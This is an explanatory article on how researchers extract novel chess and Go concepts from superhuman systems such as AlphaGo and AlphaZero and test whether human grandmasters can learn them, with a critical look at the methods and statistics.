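# Teaching human experts the concepts that superhuman AI systems discover

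## What it means to learn a concept from a machine

A superhuman system is a computer program that outperforms the best human experts at a defined task, such as winning at chess or predicting the shape of a protein. Many such systems learn from data or from practice against themselves, and training gives them a skill without an explanation of how it works. Some of what they learn may be new to people but still possible for people to learn. Researchers in several fields have tried to identify this knowledge and teach it to experts, including chess grandmasters, physicians and mathematicians. They hope to advance human skill, and some also hope that people who keep learning from such systems will remain able to judge what the systems do.

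The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to enclose more of it than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo left a group of its own stones and played on the fifth line from the edge, beside a lone white stone. One commentator thought the move was a mistake. Google put the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000. Lee spent nearly fifteen minutes on his reply. AlphaGo won the game and took the match 4–1.

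The next day, Kierulf (2016) pointed out in *AlphaGo Don’t Care* that move 37 gave a purpose to an exchange AlphaGo had made at move 15, much earlier than professionals usually make it. Full commentaries by three professional players, which drew on AlphaGo's assessments during the games, did not come out until September, as the American Go E-Journal reported in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”* (2016). The move has held up under later analysis by the Go program KataGo, which would play on the same point after making one other exchange, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019).

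Anyone who watched AlphaGo play move 37 against Lee Sedol could repeat it in the same position, but that position is unlikely to recur. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that by move 21, about 99 percent of the opening sequences in its collection of professional games had never been played before. Memorising move 37 is therefore of little use, but a player who understands why it worked might find a different move in another position for the same reason.

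### Concepts, and the part only the machine has

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines a concept as a "unit of knowledge". Knowledge is information that helps someone solve a task, and a unit contains nothing irrelevant to that task. For example, a person who has learned what a beak is can use it to recognise birds, including birds that did not appear in the lesson. A concept can therefore be tested by teaching it to another person or system and checking whether it helps them with new cases. Move 37 on its own fails this test, though the idea behind it might pass.

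Schut and colleagues describe which concepts are worth looking for with a picture of two overlapping sets, which one of them, the DeepMind researcher Been Kim, introduced in 2022. *H* is what humans represent, and *M* is what a machine represents. Most work on interpreting neural networks has stayed in the overlap, *M* ∩ *H*, looking inside the machine for ideas that people already had. *H* − *M* is what only people know. *M* − *H* is machine-unique knowledge, which a system has learned and people do not yet have.

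This picture is imprecise in ways that matter later. Schut and colleagues treat "what a system represents" and "what it knows" as interchangeable, though a network could carry information it never uses. They also count new connections between familiar ideas as part of *M* − *H*. That seems right for a game with centuries of theory, where a wholly new idea is a lot to expect, but it sets a lower standard, since a known manoeuvre qualifies if it occurs in a position where no human would think of it. *H* also changes over time, because a machine's concept becomes part of the overlap once enough people have learned it.

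Humans also cannot learn everything in *M* − *H*. Schut and colleagues use the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the zone of proximal development, the range of things that a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help from a teacher or a more capable peer. A person can be taught the machine-unique knowledge that falls inside their zone. The zone depends on the learner, which is one reason to start with the strongest learners. Schut and colleagues worked with four grandmasters, who improved at positions built around AlphaZero's concepts. But the idea doesn't let us tell beforehand where the zone ends. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) give AlphaFold as an example that so far lies outside it. The program predicts protein structures at a superhuman level, but they judge that its discoveries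 have not given people new intuitions about how proteins fold.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Much of the work on machine concepts is about AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself, without imitating human games. It has two parts, a neural network and a tree search, and a concept could come from either.

A neural network is a series of simple calculations arranged in layers. The first layer takes in a list of numbers that describes the board, each layer turns the list it receives into another list, and the last layer produces the answer. The lists in between are the network's internal activations. The activations at a given layer can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, called the latent space. Nobody assigns the numbers a meaning, but positions that share a feature, such as an exposed king, often lie further along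 one direction in this space. A researcher who has found this direction, called a concept vector, can measure how strongly a new position shows the feature. Schut and colleagues make what they call a strong assumption, that concepts take the form of straight directions. They rely on it because it has worked across many networks, and they accept that they may miss concepts a network stores in another form.

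AlphaZero's network gives two answers for each position. One is a probability for every possible move, in effect a shortlist of candidates. The other is an estimate of how the game will end. (The original AlphaGo had a separate network for each job, as Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* describes.)

The tree search then looks ahead from the position on the board. It follows a line of play, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has seldom tried. When the line reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that estimate to update its value for each move in the line. After many repetitions, AlphaZero plays the move that the search has visited most. During training, the network learns to predict both the search's choices and the results of the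 games, so it can estimate without searching some of what the search first found by calculation.

Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman ability: sheer computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. They set the first aside. If a move is good only because a program checked a vast number of continuations and found no refutation, there may be no compact idea behind it, and the lesson for a human player is to calculate more, which the player cannot do. AlphaGo began its training on thousands of expert games, according to Google DeepMind, but imitating those games can hardly have produced a move as rare as Move 37. The move could have come from judgement acquired in self-play or from look-ahead during the game, and the move alone does not show which.

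### Michie's criteria

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed three criteria for machine learning. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in a form that people can read. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches this to a human, whose own performance then improves. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, places AlphaGo and most of modern machine learning at the weak level.

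"Improves" needs a comparison, because people also learn by looking at examples unaided. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write the comparison down. Draw two groups at random from the same population. One studies a set of worked examples; the other studies the machine's explanations of those examples. Both then face new cases with the study material out of sight. If τ_h is the average score of the group that studied alone and τ_ex the average score of the group that had the explanations, the effect of the machine's teaching is

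$$E_{ex} = \tau_{ex} - \tau_{h}$$

and a system can count as ultra-strong only if this difference is reliably above zero.

The subtraction matters because the difference can be negative. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai et al., 2020) found that in simple two-player games, a machine's explanation helped people when it stayed within a "cognitive window", a limit on how much an explanation may demand of the learner. People given explanations outside the window did significantly worse than people given no help. A quality rating cannot replace the experiment. Ai et al. (2025) built a pipeline in which language models write explanations of what a logic-learning program has found. On the tasks from two earlier studies, a game and a sorting algorithm, language models acting as judges rated the pipeline's explanations above the studies' hand-written templates. But people who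 learned a strategy for finding faults in circuits from the pipeline's explanations did no better than people who taught themselves.

The ultra-strong criterion could also apply to machines that do science. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) surveys systems that form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their beliefs. One could test whether people can learn a discovery made by such a system and then do better on new problems. This is an attractive test of whether scientists can use what the machine has produced, but it looks too strict as a test of whether the machine has discovered anything at all, because a true and useful result might lie outside every living scientist's zone of proximal development.

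### Three grades of evidence

Claims that people have learned from a machine rest on very different kinds of observation. Three grades of evidence cover most of them:

1. *Agreement.* The learner makes the machine's choice on cases that the machine's solutions have already covered.
2. *Transfer.* The learner studies the machine's solutions and then does better on new cases, without the machine's help.
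3. *Statement.* The learner puts the idea into words, and the words are correct.

Agreement with the machine is the easiest evidence of learning to collect and the weakest, since memory alone can produce it. A transfer test rules out plain recall if the new cases are really new and a comparison group shows how much people gain from practice alone. Even then, the learner may have picked up a cruder rule of thumb that happens to work on the test, rather than the machine's concept.

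A correct statement of the concept shows an observer what the learner picked up, and it lets the learner pass the idea to someone who never saw the machine. But stating a concept and applying it are separate skills. Experts often do well what they cannot describe, and a student can recite a principle without being able to apply it. A statement can also be accurate but too vague to use. Google DeepMind (2017) summed up AlphaGo's strategy as a spirit of flexibility and open-mindedness, which may well be true but doesn't help a player choose a move. The most convincing evidence therefore combines a statement with success on new cases. Brinkmann and colleagues collected all three kinds of evidence in one experiment, in which people learned to solve a puzzle from machine players. The researchers recorded how often a person's moves matched the machine's, how many points people earned on puzzles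 they had not seen, and whether people described the strategy when asked to write it down.

The history of professional Go since 2016 shows how much harder this is without an experiment. Shin and colleagues used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, measuring how much each move lowered the player's win rate compared with KataGo's preferred move. The quality of the moves barely improved for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of superhuman programs in 2017. Access to the programs seems to have mattered. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of the evidence, describes a comparison in which Korean players who lacked the software while serving in the army did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

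Professional Go players may have learned concepts from AI, memorised its moves, or both. Human moves have matched the machine's far more often since 2017, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* raises the possibility that people are copying. Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation could explain the improvement. They found that scores also rose among the roughly 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, and among moves 21 to 50, where the whole board is nearly always new. They conclude that memorisation "cannot be the sole explanation", which their tests support. But part of a new board can still be familiar. Go players learn many standard local sequences by heart, and repeating one memorised from a program will raise a player's score even in a game that nobody has played before. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may be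 its second choice, which the player could also have memorised. Game records don't include the reasons for moves, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from concepts and how much from memorisation. Separating the two requires controlling what learners have seen and then choosing the cases they face next.

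## How new chess concepts were extracted from AlphaZero

Before looking for new concepts in AlphaZero, researchers checked whether it had learned concepts that human players already use. Although AlphaZero had never seen a human game, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many of these concepts in its activations, including material (the total value of a side's pieces) and king safety.

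McGrath and colleagues used linear probes, which estimate a concept's value as a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. They fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested the estimates on 30,000 others. If the estimates are accurate, a weighted sum is enough to extract the concept from that layer. Many of the correct values came from Stockfish, a strong chess engine whose programmers had written functions for concepts such as king safety and mobility. The researchers added 116 functions of their own.

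The researchers fitted a separate probe for every concept at every layer and at a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at successive stages of training. For roughly the first 32,000 training steps, many of the concepts were hard to detect in any layer. After that, probe accuracy rose steeply through the early layers and usually levelled off or fell after about the tenth. Probes fitted to the raw board or to an untrained network did poorly, so the trained network's calculations must have made the concepts detectable.

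A probe can also detect information that the network does not use. Stockfish's measure of imbalance between the two sides' pieces was readable in AlphaZero's early layers, but it had almost no bearing on how AlphaZero evaluated a position. The plateau also does not show whether the later layers only select a move or compute features that were not on the researchers' list. When McGrath and colleagues split the activations into recurring components without using labels, they could not explain most of those in the later layers.

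In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues reported a steeper decline in a different kind of network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed four of its 18 layers for six strategic concepts, such as a knight outpost, where pawns support a knight deep in the opponent's position. Accuracy was as high as 85 percent in early layers but only 50 to 65 percent by layer 15, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

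Lomasov and colleagues call the deeper representations "alien", a stronger word than their results justify. The last layers have to turn a description of the board into a choice of move, and they could drop a fact about a knight once they no longer need it, without replacing it with a non-human concept. The researchers also tested 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places and so makes memorised openings useless. Their best probe's accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. They take this as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns, which is consistent with its play dropping close to amateur level in Chess960.

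A probe can detect only concepts that somebody has already defined, so finding knowledge unique to machines requires a method that works without labels. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues present the best-developed one in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of their 2023 preprint.

### Choosing the positions and the lines

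The method starts from positions where AlphaZero's choice of move changed late in training. Schut and colleagues compared the final network with an earlier checkpoint rated 75 points lower on Elo, the standard chess rating system. Under the Elo formula, the stronger side should then score about 0.61 points per game, counting a draw as half a point. They had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from many different openings, because its games are otherwise repetitive. They kept the 3,974 positions where the two networks chose different moves. The weaker version was already very strong, so the difference between the two choices is unlikely to be elementary.

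For each of these positions, they ran AlphaZero's tree search and took the line it selected, meaning the sequence of best moves for both sides. They contrasted it with inferior lines that the same search had considered and rejected. A line counted as inferior if its estimated outcome was at least 0.20 lower, its number of visits was at least 10 percent lower, or both. These thresholds matter because the search sometimes chooses between equally good lines, and such choices are uninformative.

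When the gap is real, Schut and colleagues assume that a concept explains it. The chosen line may increase something desirable, such as the activity of White's pieces, or avoid something undesirable, such as losing a piece. Either way, some property should differ between the two lines, and if the network represents that property as a direction, the direction should separate their activations.

### Finding the vector

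For a position and a layer, the method looks for the vector *v* that solves

$$\min_{v}\ \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v^\top z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\ j \le \tilde{T}$$

The vector $v$ holds one weight for each activation in the layer. $z_t^{+}$ is the list of activations for the position that arises $t$ moves into the chosen line, counting each player's move separately. $z_{t,j}^{-}$ is the corresponding list for an inferior line that branches off at step $j$. $v^\top z$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the products to score how strongly the position shows the concept. The constraint requires the chosen line to score at least as high as every inferior line, at every step. $T$ is the length of the lines, either five or ten moves, and $\tilde{T}$ is the last step at which an inferior line may branch off, five moves before the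 end. When the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Many vectors can satisfy the constraints, and the first part of the formula picks one. The term $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Minimizing it tends to set most weights to exactly zero, so the solution uses only a few of the layer's numbers. Schut and colleagues use this sparsity to implement their requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant.

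Taken literally, the formula has a useless solution in which every weight is zero. Both lines then always score zero, so every constraint holds, and no other vector has a smaller sum. The version that Lomasov and colleagues adapted for their transformer has the same problem. A working program must exclude this solution, for instance by requiring the chosen line to outscore the other by at least 1.

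A toy example with that margin shows how the calculation works. Suppose that a layer had only three numbers and that the search had compared one chosen line with one inferior line over two steps:

| | Chosen line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (4, 5, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 3, −1) |
| Step 2 | (5, 3, 2) | (3, 4, 2) | (2, −1, 0) |

If only step 1 counted, the vector with the smallest total weight would be (0, ⅓, 0), which puts all the weight on the second number, where the difference is largest. Its total weight is ⅓, and it gives a margin of exactly 1. But at step 2 it ranks the inferior line higher, at 1⅓ against 1 for the chosen line. The vector with the smallest total weight that works at both steps is (½, 0, 0). It scores the chosen line at 2 and the inferior line at 1 at step 1, then 2½ and 1½ at step 2. Only the first number is consistently higher in the chosen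 line. It may track how much space White controls, but the calculation doesn't identify what it represents.

The example also shows why Schut and colleagues add inferior lines that branch off at later steps, because each one can eliminate a direction that fitted by accident. Accidental fits are much harder to eliminate in the real network. The layer they relied on most, layer 19, has 16,384 numbers, or 256 for each square of the board, while the lines from one position supply a few dozen constraints at most. With so many weights to adjust, some vector will nearly always satisfy all the constraints, whether or not a concept explains the choice. A direction that tracks only who is winning would often satisfy them too. The existence of a vector is therefore weak evidence, and the case for the method depends on the later tests.

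### Trying the method on known concepts

Schut and colleagues first ran the optimisation on concepts that people had already labelled, and measured how often the constraints held on positions not used in the optimisation. At layer 19, the constraints held 99 percent of the time for the presence of a given piece, 92 percent for strategic themes from training puzzles, and 76 percent for Stockfish's concepts. Ten positions were often enough to come close to full accuracy for the pieces, and 10 to 25 for the strategic themes.

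Results for the individual Stockfish concepts varied widely around the average. The constraints for each side's mobility held in every test, while those for one measure of pawns held in only 30 percent, which is worse than guessing. One measure of White's king safety scored zero at layer 19 and 100 percent at the next layer, so either the fit is unstable or the test sets were very small. The results for the strategic themes are more relevant to discovery, because the researchers compared lines from the search, as they later did for unknown concepts. However, they tested each theme's vector on more puzzles of the same theme, so a vector that merely tracked who was winning might also have passed.

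A different test asks whether the network uses the direction. The researchers took the activations *z* for a puzzle, pushed them towards the concept vector and let the network choose a move from the altered activations:

$$\tilde{z} = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\|z\|}{\|v\|}\,v$$

Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original the concept vector replaces, and $\beta$ sets the length of the added vector relative to the original. AlphaZero's network found the thematic solution more often after this change, as expected if the direction affects the choice of move.

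However, the best value of $\beta$ was only 0.01. At $\alpha$ = ½, the formula halves the original activations and adds a vector one two-hundredth of their original length, so some of the effect could come from the halving. The comparison between vectors is more convincing because the halving was the same for all of them, yet those that had done better on the held-back positions also raised the number of solved puzzles by more. This is evidence, from known human themes, that the network uses at least some of the directions the method finds. The new concepts had to pass other tests.

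### The teachability filter

Many of the candidate vectors apply to only one position. To remove them, Schut and colleagues tested whether a weaker network could learn from each candidate.

The researchers first collected prototypes by running the search on further positions from AlphaZero's games and keeping those in which the chosen line scored at least as high on the candidate vector as an inferior line at every step. They divided these prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. The student was the latest AlphaZero checkpoint whose top move matched the final network's on less than 20 percent of the positions. This earlier version could play chess but did not seem to have learned the concept.

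The student then trained on the first set, adjusting its move probabilities to match those of the final network. The researchers then counted how often the student and the final network preferred the same move on the test set. Training on any of the final network's choices might help the student, so they also trained a copy of the same student on the network's choices in random positions from AlphaZero's games. They considered a concept teachable if the student learned more from its prototypes than from the random positions.

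For the concepts whose learning curves Schut and colleagues published, fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that AlphaZero needed between 10,000 and 250,000 further training steps of self-play to reach on the same concept. The student had not seen the test positions before, so it could not have memorised the answers.

Students that trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students that had trained on random positions. The prototypes may therefore be good chess lessons in general, and some of the gain may have little to do with the particular concept. Schut and colleagues address this with a further experiment in their preprint. They used regression to map which concepts tend to occur together, taught a student one concept, and tested it on others. Its gain over a student with random training was significantly larger on concepts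 that the map linked to the lesson than on unlinked concepts. The lessons therefore teach something specific, though how specific is less clear because the map contains 29 percent of all possible links.

The filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues link this figure to the rule for choosing the student. They do not separate concepts that no student could learn from concepts that every checkpoint had already learned too well to serve as the student, so the figure does not measure how often teaching failed.

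### The novelty filter

Every club player may already know a concept that a network can learn, so Schut and colleagues compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters to look for concepts that people lack.

The researchers took 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games, ran them through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations at several layers. For each layer they computed the rank of the activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. At layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, the rank was 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. At layer 23, where the network begins to work out its move probabilities, the ranks were 6,544 and 6,771. The two layers they measured in between showed little or no difference, so they looked for new concepts in layers 19 and 23.

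Schut and colleagues treat the rank as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts, and by that measure AlphaZero's games contain about 5 percent more concepts than the human games at layer 19. But rank counts every independent direction equally, however weak, and a strange arrangement of pieces can add a direction even if it involves no new concept. As a check, they also computed the rank of the raw board descriptions. It was slightly higher for the human games, 730 against 728, so AlphaZero's positions do not look more varied in their raw descriptions. This check is weak, since almost every kind of piece had stood on almost every square in both samples, and that alone may explain why the two ranks are so close.

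The filter itself works on single vectors. From each set of activations the researchers extracted basis vectors, a set of perpendicular directions from which they could rebuild the activations. They then asked how well a candidate *v* could be rebuilt from the first *k* of them:

$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\|v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\|^2$$

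The vectors $u_i^{h}$ come from the human games and $u_i^{a}$ from AlphaZero's, while $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are the weights that give the best fit. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the amplification test.) Each term is the error that remains after the best fit, so the score is positive when the vectors from AlphaZero's games rebuild the concept better than those from human games. In the toy example, suppose that human games varied mainly in the second number and AlphaZero's mainly in the first. With *k* = 1, the human basis could rebuild none of the vector (½, 0, 0), leaving an error of ¼, and AlphaZero's basis would rebuild it exactly, so the novelty score would be ¼.

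Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of *k* they tried. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the teachability filter. Of 1,000 candidates, 24 passed the first filter and about 17 passed both.

One surviving concept has a prototype position in which White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

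### Four assumptions

The method assumes that concepts are straight directions, and it favors sparse ones, which use few of the layer's numbers. The preference for sparsity may be more doubtful than the assumption of straight directions. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) is based on the view that networks store features in superposition, with a single number contributing to several features. If that holds for AlphaZero, a simple concept could be spread over hundreds of numbers, and the sparsest vector would capture only part of it or a blend of several concepts. Researchers now often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features before trying to interpret them.

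Schut and colleagues look for one concept per plan, though they accept that a plan may have several. A queen retreat might both prevent a threat and prepare an advance on the other side of the board, and a single vector would merge the two reasons. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends their method to separate such reasons. It still contrasts better and worse lines, but learns a dictionary of features from them, some tied to the better line and some to the worse. It also uses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, so other people can check the work. Nobody outside DeepMind can rerun the original extraction, because AlphaZero and its games are proprietary.

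Researchers can also contrast lines without using activations. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) have language models look for properties that appear in one continuation but not in the other, and they score an explanation by how well its motifs carry over to new positions. This avoids the question of how a network stores a concept, but limits the search to properties that a language model can name.

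The claim that the concepts are new is the least secure. The basis vectors come from a sample of games, but people also know chess ideas that they rarely play, either because they studied and rejected them or because the ideas are too risky against a human opponent. The filter also measures how prominent a direction is in the two samples, so a concept that grandmasters use occasionally and AlphaZero uses constantly could pass. Testing the filter on well-known strategic themes would show how often it classifies old ideas as new.

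AlphaZero's games are also a narrow sample, and another training run might have produced a different list of novel concepts. McGrath and colleagues trained the system four times and compared how likely each network was to answer the Ruy Lopez opening with the Berlin Defence. The probability was around 90 percent for two of the networks and less than 8 percent for the other two.

The last assumption is that an earlier version of AlphaZero can stand in for a human learner. The student has the same architecture as its teacher and was already developing into it, so the lessons may only speed up a change that further training would have brought anyway. It also learns from the teacher's full set of move probabilities, while a person sees a few example lines and has to guess the reason behind them. Schut and colleagues concede that teaching a network may differ inherently from teaching people. Their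 four grandmasters did improve, but the filter could not have shown in advance which concepts each of them would learn, and it may have discarded concepts that a person would have grasped at once. An engine trained to play like a human of a given strength might be a more realistic student.

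## Four grandmasters study AlphaZero's concepts

Schut and colleagues tested four top grandmasters on 13 of the concepts that had passed both filters. They name the four in the acknowledgements of their 2023 preprint. Vladimir Kramnik was world champion from 2000 to 2007. Hou Yifan is a four-time women's world champion, and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave won the 2021 world title in blitz, a very fast form of chess. Dommaraju Gukesh was a teenager during the study and became world champion in December 2024. The published scores are anonymous.

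### Solve, study, solve again

The experiment had three phases. Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in puzzles that were prototypes of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In the second phase, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's solutions. In the third, they tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts, again about four for each. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the first and last phases at random. They count 36 to 48 puzzles per player, but this includes the repeated puzzles from the second phase, so each player saw at most 24 to 32 different positions.

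The players worked at home. They had two hours for the first set of puzzles, one hour for study and two hours for the final set. This gave them seven to ten minutes for each puzzle they had to solve.

Each solution showed AlphaZero's preferred line and a few alternatives from its search. The grandmasters got no verbal explanation, and nobody told them which puzzles belonged to the same concept. Chess trainers often teach a theme through a series of puzzles, so the format was familiar. It also meant the researchers didn't have to explain concepts they couldn't confidently put into words. But the players had to work out which positions belonged together and what those positions had in common.

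An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's. The players also wrote down their thoughts, and under the preprint's marking rule, a player who gave the right move for the wrong reason did not get the point. The scores are therefore more informative than a count of matching moves, but they also depend on somebody's judgement of the written comments.

All four players did better after studying the solutions:

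| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

These counts come from the journal version, which gives grandmaster 4's final score as 7 of 15. The preprint gives that score as 44 percent, though its other percentages match the journal version's. The 15 may be a misprint for 16, because 7 of 16 fits both the preprint's 44 percent and the gain of 6 percentage points that the journal version reports for grandmaster 4. If so, the final total is 24 of 52, or 46 percent.

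The players solved a quarter of the puzzles before they saw any of AlphaZero's solutions, which casts some doubt on the claim that the concepts were new to people. Right moves made for the wrong reasons didn't count as correct, so the grandmasters could probably find some of the ideas without being taught.

### A detour by a bishop

For one concept, the number of correct answers rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. In one first-phase puzzle for this concept, White must choose where to put a bishop on the ninth move. The grandmaster chose e3 (column e, row 3), a natural square that brings the bishop into play and supports the centre. AlphaZero instead moves it two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5.

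Black can chase the bishop away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The result is the position the grandmaster wanted, with the same player to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6. Pawns cannot move backwards, and this one will be part of the shelter around Black's king if the king castles on that side.

The difference matters in one possible continuation. Black castles, the players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, which opens a line for a black bishop to attack the queen. White captures the knight instead of moving the queen. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop.

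Players usually value a queen at nine points and a knight and bishop at six together, so White has given up material even with the extra pawn. But White's pieces are active and Black's king is exposed. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better if Black's pawn is on h6 and losing if the pawn is still on h7. Whether Black's attack on the queen works therefore depends on the bishop's detour.

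Black does not have to enter this line, so the queen sacrifice cannot be the whole reason for the bishop move. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess website Lichess, gives a simpler reason. If the bishop goes straight to e3, Black can exchange one knight, move the other aside and advance a pawn to f5 with a good position. That advance is weaker once Black has moved a pawn to h6.

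Another puzzle for the same concept starts with a quiet queen move. Five moves later in AlphaZero's line, White sacrifices a pawn near its own king to open the position. The grandmaster missed this plan too. After seeing the solution, they could explain what the queen move prevented and protected, but called the pawn advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to reach longer-term goals, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. Strong players already know each of these ideas, and the researchers say the novelty is in how AlphaZero combines them. They acknowledge that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. To find out, they mapped how the concept vector relates to the vectors for known concepts. The concept was linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which fits the puzzles but would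 also fit many other chess positions.

The improvement from 0 to 2 is also too small to show that the grandmaster learned this concept. Suppose a player learned nothing and had a one-in-four chance of solving each puzzle, the average rate before study. The chance of solving none of the first four and at least two of the next four would be about 8 percent, so one such result among 13 concepts would be unsurprising.

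### Space before material

The preprint also describes a concept that the grandmaster who studied it did not learn. In the positions for this concept, AlphaZero prioritized space over material. Space is the part of the board that a side controls, which gives its pieces room to move and restricts the opponent's. Schut and colleagues leave this case out of the main text of the journal version, although a failure is at least as informative as a success in this kind of study.

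A player who gives up material for space takes an immediate, easily counted loss for an advantage that may take many moves to appear. If the player's later moves are inaccurate, the advantage can disappear and leave the player short of material. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed ideas about what matters in a position, while AlphaZero puts less weight on material. They also point out that AlphaZero learned to play optimally, whereas people play against opponents who get tired, run short of time and make mistakes. A grandmaster might therefore understand the trade and still have a sensible reason to avoid it.

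The players' written comments show that in some puzzles a grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move but then chose another. Schut and colleagues call this overthinking and list it among the factors that may have affected the scores. When it happened before study, the player scored zero on an idea they had already found, and when it happened afterwards, the score didn't reflect something they may have learned.

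A more serious objection from Lichess is that a grandmaster may know the concept, see that it applies and still miss one critical move in the calculation. In the bishop puzzle, provoking a pawn move is a well-known idea, but its advantage in the sharpest line depends on a queen sacrifice several moves later. On this view, the players failed before study more because they calculated less well than AlphaZero than because they lacked a concept. Schut and colleagues chose their concepts by contrasting lines from a search, so the method could well favour positions where calculation matters. But weaker calculation does not explain why the players did better later, unless the final puzzles were easier or studying the solutions taught them what to calculate.

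### How much four players can show

Across all the puzzles, the success rate rose by about 22 percentage points. If each puzzle were an independent trial, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain would be

$$0.22 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{52}+\frac{0.47 \times 0.53}{51}} \approx 0.22 \pm 0.18$$

or from about 4 to 40 points. The puzzles were not independent, however, because each player solved many of them. Treating the four players' gains as the data gives an interval from roughly zero to 45 points. Four players who learned nothing, and were equally likely to go up or down, would all improve about one time in 16.

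Grandmaster 1 contributed 5 of the 11 additional solutions. Without this player, the total rises from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, a gain of 16 percentage points. Even if every puzzle is treated as independent, the interval runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 38. Grandmasters 1 and 3 had the same final score, so grandmaster 1's larger gain is due entirely to a lower starting score. A player who solves nothing in the first round can only stay level or improve, and a player who does unusually badly is likely to do better the next time even without any teaching.

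Schut and colleagues also report that scores improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which they call statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because the number of solved puzzles can change only by whole numbers, and even the least variable set of changes that fits the published results has a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain is still more than two standard errors above zero, but this calculation treats the 13 concepts as independent when only four people supplied the answers. Schut and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger study.

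### What else could have raised the scores

The final puzzles may have been easier. Random allocation prevents deliberate bias, but with four puzzles in each group, one or two easy ones can produce most of a concept's gain. Each grandmaster also studied a different set of concepts, which let the researchers test more concepts but made it impossible to tell whether a large gain came from a good learner or an easy concept.

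The grandmasters could also have learned what kind of answer was usually correct. After seeing a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero passed over the obvious move, a player might distrust their own first choice and look for something stranger. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they call priming. They argue that grandmasters are less susceptible to it because they already search for hidden ideas routinely. That is plausible, but experienced players can still learn what to expect from an unfamiliar test, and a general habit of looking for quiet or paradoxical moves would have helped with many of these puzzles.

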